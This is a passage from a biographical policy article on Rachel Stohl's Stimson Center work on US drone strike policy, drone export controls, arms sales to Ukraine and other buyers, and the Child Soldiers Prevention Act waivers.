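For the next study, Stohl worked for a year with eleven experts. Four had served on the 2014 task force, but the new members came largely from the programme's critics, including Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's Hina Shamsi had co-written the "PlayStation mentality" criticism that the task force rejected in 2014. Another member, Paul Scharre, had interviewed Stohl about norms for drones in the Center for a New American Security's *Drones Podcast Series* (2017). The experts advised, and the Stimson Center took responsibility for the text. The Open Society Foundations funded the study, and one of their advisers was in the group.

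The plan appeared in June 2018 and found American policy "less restrained, less transparent, and less accountable" under Donald Trump. Obama's guidance had required a "continuing, imminent threat" and near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Trump reportedly dropped the need for an imminent threat, lowered the test for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" and let commanders approve more strikes themselves. He kept the rule on civilians. The plan's account of these changes relied mainly on press reports because the new rules were secret, though Stohl also met National Security Council staff in October 2017.

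The plan's figures support the claim of escalation, but the increase was less dramatic than its language suggests. Trump authorised at least 80 strikes in his first year, compared with a yearly average of about 69 under Obama. The increase was clearest in Somalia, which had 22 strikes in one year after 21 in the previous five. According to the plan, the Pentagon had begun to report strikes in groups, so the real total may have been higher.

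Stohl had been more measured the previous autumn. In *Stohl* (2017), a Stimson Center press statement, she said it was surprising how much of Obama's guidance Trump had kept, and added that the guidance had never been sufficient. The plan made nineteen recommendations to the administration and Congress, most of which asked the government to publish its rules, count the dead and investigate its mistakes. In Defense One's *Drone Strikes Expand, Hustling the US Down a Risky Path*, Stohl wrote that American practice was setting "a de facto international standard" for other countries.

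### Drone exports

Drone exports were closer to Stohl's earlier work. The main international limit on them is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987 that now has 35 members. Its strictest class, Category I, covers unmanned systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should normally refuse to export these, under a "strong presumption of denial". The founders were thinking of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but large drones later met the same criteria.

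In February 2015 the Obama administration issued a separate policy for exports of military drones. Buyers had to promise to obey international law, to use force only where the law allowed it, not to use drones unlawfully against their own people and, where appropriate, to train their operators. Stohl called the policy an important but "limited first step" in the Arms Control Association's *Exercising Restraint* (2015). Most of the policy was still classified, and it did not explain how Washington would enforce the promises. She also thought range and payload were poor measures of danger, since a swarm of small drones could fall below the limits on both and still be highly lethal.

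The administration then sought wider support by publishing a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones in October 2016. The declaration states that international law applies to them and calls for more openness about sales. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, counted 44 participating countries at the launch and 48 by the end of the month, while the 2018 action plan gives 53. China, Israel, Russia and India did not join.

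Stohl called the effort "both desirable and needed" but said that it set too low a bar. She reported critics' fear that the text was so vague that it would give governments a "blank check" and legitimise past American strikes. In Army Times' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration*, she herself objected that the declaration's standards were lower than those in American law, and that US companies would therefore face stricter rules than their competitors. The Aerospace Industries Association (2016), by contrast, welcomed the declaration and expected faster approval of exports to countries that followed it.

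Her doubts about the declaration's effect have held up better. In *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, Lin-Greenberg (2016) also expected it to fail and thought it might backfire. In June 2018 a small group of governments was still drafting the detailed standards that were supposed to follow, and China, by then a major drone exporter, was not involved.

Trump loosened the American rules in April 2018, when he allowed companies to sell armed drones directly to foreign governments. In June 2020 his administration prepared to treat some Category I drones as less restricted Category II drones. Stohl objected in an article for Common Dreams (2020), a progressive news site. "A presumption of denial is NOT a no," she wrote; it only made officials work harder to justify a sale. She argued that the change would not help companies sell smaller drones, which the strict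 limit had never covered. She repeated a warning from her CDI years that the United States loses control of the weapons it hands over, and added that many buyers knew its threats to stop future sales were empty. She wanted Congress to approve every drone export.

This went further than the task force had. Its members had asked whether the presumption of denial only helped foreign manufacturers, and had warned that the United States would lose influence if buyers went elsewhere. Stohl conceded that China, Israel and Turkey were already selling aggressively, but did not think this justified weakening an international agreement. The disagreement is over how much influence a seller keeps. Stohl argued that buyers ignore American conditions, in which case the United States loses little by refusing a sale, but if some buyers do respect them, a refusal may send those buyers to a supplier that sets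 none.

U.S. policy has since moved further from her position. In September 2025 the State Department stopped treating certain advanced drones like missiles, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to 'Open New Markets,' State Department Says* (2025). In August 2026 the Commerce Department eased its own controls. National security controls now generally start at three hours of flying time, up from 30 minutes, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026). Many of the small drones whose use in swarms had worried Stohl fly for less than three hours.

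### What the government adopted

Obama partly adopted several of the proposals before he left office. In July 2016 he ordered yearly reports on strikes and deaths outside war zones, and told agencies to consider evidence from non-governmental groups about civilian casualties. His administration released a redacted version of its strike guidance the same year, and in December it published a report on the legal basis for using force. The joint declaration and the export policy partly met the fifth and seventh recommendations. But the CIA kept a role in the strikes, and there is no public sign of a full cost-benefit review or an independent commission. The Trump administration then missed the May 2018 deadline for the next yearly report.

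The three measures on openness closely match three of the six steps Stohl had proposed that February. The Stimson Center credits the "continued spotlight" from her and the center with increasing transparency, but it offers no evidence from inside the administration, and the changes have other explanations. Obama had promised more openness before the task force existed, and a lawsuit forced the release of the strike guidance. The review of export rules was nearly complete when the task force reported, and Congress had already set the deadline for opening American airspace. Stohl's work may have added pressure, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

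The 2014 report's effect on the debate is easier to see. Spencer Ackerman of the *Guardian* wrote that it indicated "a shift in elite consensus" about drones. The British magazine *Prospect* shortlisted the Stimson Center in its think tank awards for the drone work that Stohl led. The report also helped inform a New York production of the play *Grounded*, in which Anne Hathaway played a drone pilot.

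### Officials and antiwar critics

In his May 2013 speech, Obama defended the strikes as lawful and effective. He said that they had killed dozens of skilled al-Qaeda commanders, trainers and bomb-makers, disrupted plots and saved lives, and that the United States was fighting a just war in self-defence. The task force accepted much of this, calling the government's legal arguments "plausible" and agreeing that the strikes had brought tactical successes. But it argued that killing commanders was not the same as defeating a movement, and that a secret programme could be technically legal and still weaken the rule of law.

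One member, John Bellinger, was more favourable to the government. In *Report of the Stimson Center Task Force on Drone Policy*, Bellinger (2014) wrote that the United States had acted responsibly but needed to explain its rules before others copied it. Stohl was harsher in 2020, when she wrote that the country had lost the moral authority to lecture others because of its strikes and secrecy.

From the other side, the philosopher Laurie Calhoun argued that the reports conceded the main point. *EPIC FAIL* (2016) called the first one "rather gentle on the drone warriors" because it accepted the government's right to kill suspects by remote control and only asked for more openness. Calhoun was wrong that the government had commissioned the report and chosen its authors, since the Stimson Center did both. But several members of the group had held senior posts in the agencies that carried out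 the strikes, so it is fair to ask whether they would ever have called the strikes illegal. Their experience also gave the report its weight in Washington, and at least one human rights group, Human Rights First, called it important.

Calhoun found the 2018 plan more candid, but still concluded in the Libertarian Institute's *US Drone Policy Goes from Bad to Worse* (2018) that nobody in government read these reports. The plan sets out the argument that human rights law should govern strikes outside war zones but does not say whether it is right, so Calhoun's central objection remains unanswered.

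### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. The drones in these disputes were not autonomous in this sense, because a person decided when to fire. The 2014 task force listed autonomous weapons among the subjects it left for a possible later report.

The task force's report discussed autonomous weapons in a few paragraphs. The members wrote that autonomy could let a drone continue its mission when an enemy jams its link to the operator, but could also speed up fighting, leave people less time to decide and so lead to more mistakes. They noted that Pentagon policy did not then let any drone fire without human approval, but that senior officials could permit such weapons in future. Their sixth recommendation asked the government to review the legal, ethical and strategic implications of new drone technology, including "the possible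 future development of autonomous weapons systems". Stohl graded that recommendation "unknown" in 2016, and her published explanation does not mention autonomous weapons.

The 2018 action plan, which she directed, also leaves autonomous weapons outside its main scope. It has two sentences on the concern that drones might one day kill without "meaningful" human control, and takes no position on a ban or a treaty.

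The closest Stohl has come to addressing autonomous weapons in her own name is a remark about drones in her 2015 article. She found it "somewhat surprising" that the government had written a special export policy for one kind of weapon when its general policy on arms transfers already covered it. Autonomous weapons also raise the question of whether a new technology needs its own rules, but she did not discuss them. She does not appear to have published any signed statement on autonomous weapons or military AI since. Other people have addressed the subject for the Stimson Center. Michael Moodie and Jerry Zhang wrote the policy brief behind Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

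## Leading research at the Stimson Center and judging US arms sales

Stohl has risen from fellow to head of research programmes at the Stimson Center while continuing to publish on American arms sales. She has left writing about autonomous weapons to colleagues, but her job now extends well beyond the subjects she writes about.

### Her posts and her present job

Stohl joined the Stimson Center in October 2011 as a fellow in the Managing Across Boundaries programme, to help its project director, Brian Finlay, raise the center's profile on the arms trade and small-arms trafficking. In the center's announcement, Finlay, her new boss, called her "unquestionably the preeminent expert on the global arms trade in this country". According to the Scoville Fellowship, she was also a senior associate in that programme and later the center's managing director.

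When she wrote the Axios article *With eye on exports boost, Trump admin revises arms transfer policies* in April 2018, she was managing director and director of the Conventional Defense Program. By July 2022, when Stohl and Yousif (2022) wrote about Ukraine for Defense One, she was a vice president of research programmes. By April 2024 she was Senior Vice President of Research Programs, and she still held that post in April 2026 under Finlay, who had become president.

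The Stimson Center groups its research into five fields: trade and technology, security and strategy, human security and governance, climate and natural resources, and particular regions. Its programmes include 38 North, which studies North Korea, and one on energy and water in Southeast Asia. Most have their own directors. Stohl's title places her above them, though her official biography doesn't describe her duties. Outside grants pay for at least part of the research, including her ten-year treaty study and the 2018 drone plan.

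Stohl's most frequent co-author is Elias Yousif, a research analyst in 2022 and a deputy director by 2026. Yousif now writes most of the Conventional Defense Program's commentary on American arms sales. He wrote or co-wrote the eight latest pieces in the Stimson Center's *Managing the Arms Trade*, from June 2025 to March 2026, including three with Stohl. She and Shannon Dick wrote for the Stimson Center in 2020 about the pandemic's effect on arms makers and about openness in drone policy. She and Ryan Fletcher produced a checklist in 2023 for governments carrying out the Arms Trade Treaty, and a study of how Ukraine's suppliers report their transfers.

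### How Washington approves a sale

American weapons reach foreign governments mainly in two ways. In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government sells to another government, while in a Direct Commercial Sale, an American company sells under a State Department licence. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the steps for both.

If a government asks to buy $40 million worth of armoured vehicles from the US government, the State Department informally tells the Senate and House foreign affairs committees 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. When a committee member objects and places a "hold" on the sale, the department usually waits, but the law doesn't require it to.

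The president must then formally notify Congress, because the sale exceeds the $14 million threshold for major defence equipment. If Congress does nothing for 30 days, including any days in recess, the sale can go ahead. To stop it, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. A $12 million sale of the same vehicles would need no notification. For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the threshold rises to $25 million and the wait falls to 15 days.

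Congress has never blocked a sale with such a resolution, although the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 attempts since 1974. In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

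An emergency declaration lets the president skip the waiting period. The Biden administration used this power for Ukraine and Israel, and the second Trump administration used it in March 2026 for Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Congress can pass a law to stop a sale at any time before delivery, but it mainly influences sales during the informal stage, when its objections have changed the timing and contents of some sales.

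In a 2020 op-ed, "Yes, Congress, There Is Something You Can Do About Reckless Arms Sales", Stohl objected to arming the worst human rights violators by default. Arms sales do go through by default unless Congress acts against them.

### Weapons for Ukraine

Stohl's writing on Ukraine shows the kind of restraint she wants. In July 2022 she and Yousif published *The Risks of U.S. Military Assistance to Ukraine*. They supported the aid and credited it with much of Ukraine's success against Russia. But Washington had already sent at least $6.9 billion in arms, more than two and a half times what it provided from 2014 to 2021, and they thought Ukraine probably could not absorb so much so quickly.

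Stohl and Yousif wrote most about the risk that weapons would be diverted. By one estimate, Ukraine lost $32 billion worth of military equipment between 1992 and 1998, and its weapons turned up in wars in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Afghanistan. The Small Arms Survey found that at least 300,000 small arms and light weapons went missing between 2013 and 2015, around the time Russia seized Crimea. The new shipments included thousands of portable Stinger missiles, which can bring down aircraft. They also warned that longer-range weapons might provoke Russia, and that some Ukrainian units might misuse American arms.

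Yousif and Stohl asked for inspections suited to a war zone, checks on the units that received weapons, conditions on their use, and plans to return or destroy surplus stocks after the war. In October 2022 the Biden administration released a plan to prevent arms diversion. In *A US Plan to Prevent Arms Diversion in Ukraine is Welcome*, Yousif and Stohl called it a "first step" and said they wanted further measures. Their earlier paper may not have influenced the plan, since the Pentagon was already considering inspectors when they wrote it.

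Stohl told Responsible Statecraft (2022) that she expected "significant diversion after the conflict ends". She could still be right even if few weapons were diverted during the fighting, because armies at the front need their weapons and have less reason to sell them.

### Advice to an incoming president

Jimmy Carter issued a Conventional Arms Transfer policy in 1977, and several later presidents have issued their own. The policy states what arms sales are for and how officials should judge them, but it has no legal force. Presidents replaced it only three times in the 37 years after Carter issued his. Donald Trump then replaced Barack Obama's policy in 2018, and Joe Biden replaced Trump's in 2023.

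Trump's policy emphasised American industry, and Stohl wrote in her Axios article that it overlooked the long-term consequences of sales. Biden's policy was to refuse a transfer if the weapons were "more likely than not" to contribute to atrocities. Earlier policies had required "actual knowledge" that they would.

Two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election, Stohl and Yousif (2024), in *Fix the Arms Transfer Enterprise*, advised him to keep Biden's policy but carry it out better than Biden had. They argued that constantly rewriting the policy had left deeper faults untouched, including the belief that publishing information about sales is dangerous. They asked Trump to make notifications of commercial sales public, report the value of military aid each year by country and programme, and fix gaps in existing reports. They presented openness as a way to cut waste and reminded Trump that he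 had complained about secretive government.

One weakness in their argument for stability is that it would equally have supported keeping Trump's policy in 2023, so their preference for Biden's policy must rest on its content. They also wrote that results under the two presidents had been "remarkably consistent", since both sent arms to places where the weapons contributed to civilian harm. If so, the wording of a policy matters less than a president's willingness to refuse a sale. The proposals on public data avoid this problem, because Congress and researchers could use the figures under any policy.

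Trump did not take the main advice. He rescinded Biden's policy, reinstated his own in April 2025 and added an "America First Arms Transfer Strategy" in February 2026. Yousif and Stohl wrote in a Stimson Center commentary that the new strategy placed commercial aims above foreign policy, and that its section on transparency was meant to help manufacturers and buyers. Abramson and Klare (2026) reported in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* that the order did not mention human rights.

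### Trump's first year back

In *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* (January 2026), Yousif and Stohl compared the government-to-government sales notified to Congress in 2024 and 2025.

| Buyers' region | Proposed sales, 2024 | Proposed sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Eurasia | $76.4 billion | $37.7 billion |
| Middle East and North Africa | $36.3 billion | $29.0 billion |
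| East Asia and the Pacific | $25.1 billion | $27.1 billion |
| Western Hemisphere | $2.5 billion | $8.1 billion |
| South and Central Asia | $5.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | none | $1.2 billion |
| All regions | about $145.8 billion | $104.2 billion |

The total fell by 29%, even though Trump wanted to sell more. Yousif and Stohl did not blame the drop on a loss of trust in the United States. The 2024 total was a record, buyers need time to absorb new weapons, and large deals take months or years to negotiate. Their list of buyers supports this caution, since one proposed 2024 sale to Turkey was worth $23 billion, more than half of the drop.

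Yousif and Stohl expected distrust to matter more later. Denmark was the largest proposed buyer of 2025, at $14.6 billion, but then decided against an $8.5 billion deal for Patriot air defences. They saw a contradiction in asking allies to buy American weapons while telling them to rely less on America, because advanced weapons need continuing support from the seller.

The figures show what Washington planned to sell. Some proposed deals never happen, others end up costing less, and the data exclude commercial sales and any sales below the thresholds. Bills to raise the thresholds would therefore hide more sales from the public as well as from Congress. Yousif and Stohl also objected to the administration's wish to drop the informal review. Their objection is strong because Congress has achieved so little with formal resolutions.

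### "If we don't sell them arms, someone else will"

Supporters say arms sales strengthen allies, give Washington influence over buyers and sustain American industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, outlines these claims and rejects them. The U.S. Army War College's *Arming Allies and Partners* presents foreign military sales as a way to change the balance with China and argues for tying them more closely to American strategy.

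The Spectator's *In defense of America the arms dealer* adds that China, Russia and Iran will supply what the United States refuses to sell. It argues that the weapons are usually better coming from Washington, which can at least restrict their use. The magazine makes an exception for serial human rights abusers, so its disagreement with Stohl is partly about which buyers to refuse.

Stohl and Yousif replied in their 2024 memo that buyers weigh many political and practical factors before changing suppliers. The center had presented the evidence in a 2023 brief, *If we don’t sell it, someone else will*. Stohl moderated the public event on the brief, and Yousif spoke at it. Yousif alone wrote the op-ed version, *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth*.

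A country with American fighter jets also has American spare parts, trained crews and repair shops. If it changes supplier, it has to pay for a second system, have less-ready forces for a time, and risk losing Washington's support. Yousif added that if a few conditions are enough to drive a partner to a rival, the partnership was already weak.

The brief's two cases only partly support this argument. Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defences and lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme, yet it kept asking for American F-16s and did not turn to Russia for jets. But an American embargo from 1975 to 1978 had also pushed Turkey to build its own arms industry, which now competes for exports. Pakistan also valued its F-16s, but bought more from China when the United States suspended sales. These cases suggest that refusals do send some business elsewhere, but slowly and to the buyer's disadvantage.

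Stohl had written in 2020 that many buyers knew American threats to stop sales were empty. That is compatible with the argument about switching costs if the threats are empty because Washington seldom carries them out, which would mean the United States has influence it does not use.

### The Child Soldiers Prevention Act

Under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, the secretary of state publishes a yearly list of governments whose forces, or armed groups they support, recruited or used child soldiers. For the next fiscal year, those governments may not receive certain kinds of American help, including military training, surplus equipment, commercial arms sales and grants for buying weapons. The president can waive all or part of the ban if doing so serves the national interest and the government is taking "effective and continuing steps" to address the problem.

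In October 2011, *The Hill* published Stohl's op-ed on the law, "Obama Neglects Child Soldiers". In 2020, Dick and Stohl argued in *A Record Number of Countries Are Using Child Soldiers* that Washington was undermining a law that could encourage governments to change.

The Conventional Defense Program tracks the waivers in the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*, which records 24 countries listed since the law took effect, 15 of them for five years or more. The tracker estimates that presidents waived the ban on more than $7 billion in arms sales and aid over 14 years, about 97% of the total the law covered. The center credits the tracker to the whole programme, so Stohl's part is directing the programme and writing the articles she signed. Fletcher alone wrote the programme's 2023 op-ed on the law.

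The researchers get these totals by comparing official figures for sales and aid with each year's waivers. The Stimson Center updated its account of the method in May 2026, but the tracker's lists run only to 2024. The tracker's budget figures for aid are estimates for 2023 and 2024 and requests for 2025. The totals count authorised arms sales, which may exceed deliveries.

Even so, the 97% figure probably understates how rarely the law has penalized a government, because many listed governments had no American aid to lose. In 2019 Trump granted waivers to all seven listed countries that were due to receive aid. The other four, Iran, Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, received no aid anyway. In October 2022 Biden left a record number of countries without waivers, but Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022) cited a Human Rights Watch estimate that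 more than $230 million would still go to countries with child soldiers.

There is some evidence that a stricter policy would work. Common Dreams (2022) contrasted Somalia, which received waivers ten years in a row and kept recruiting children, with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the UN had documented only a handful of cases of child recruitment by government forces in a decade. Two countries are too few to prove the point. Presidents have defended the waivers on national security grounds, and Somalia's army is fighting an insurgency with American help, so cutting its aid would carry a risk that the tracker does not measure.
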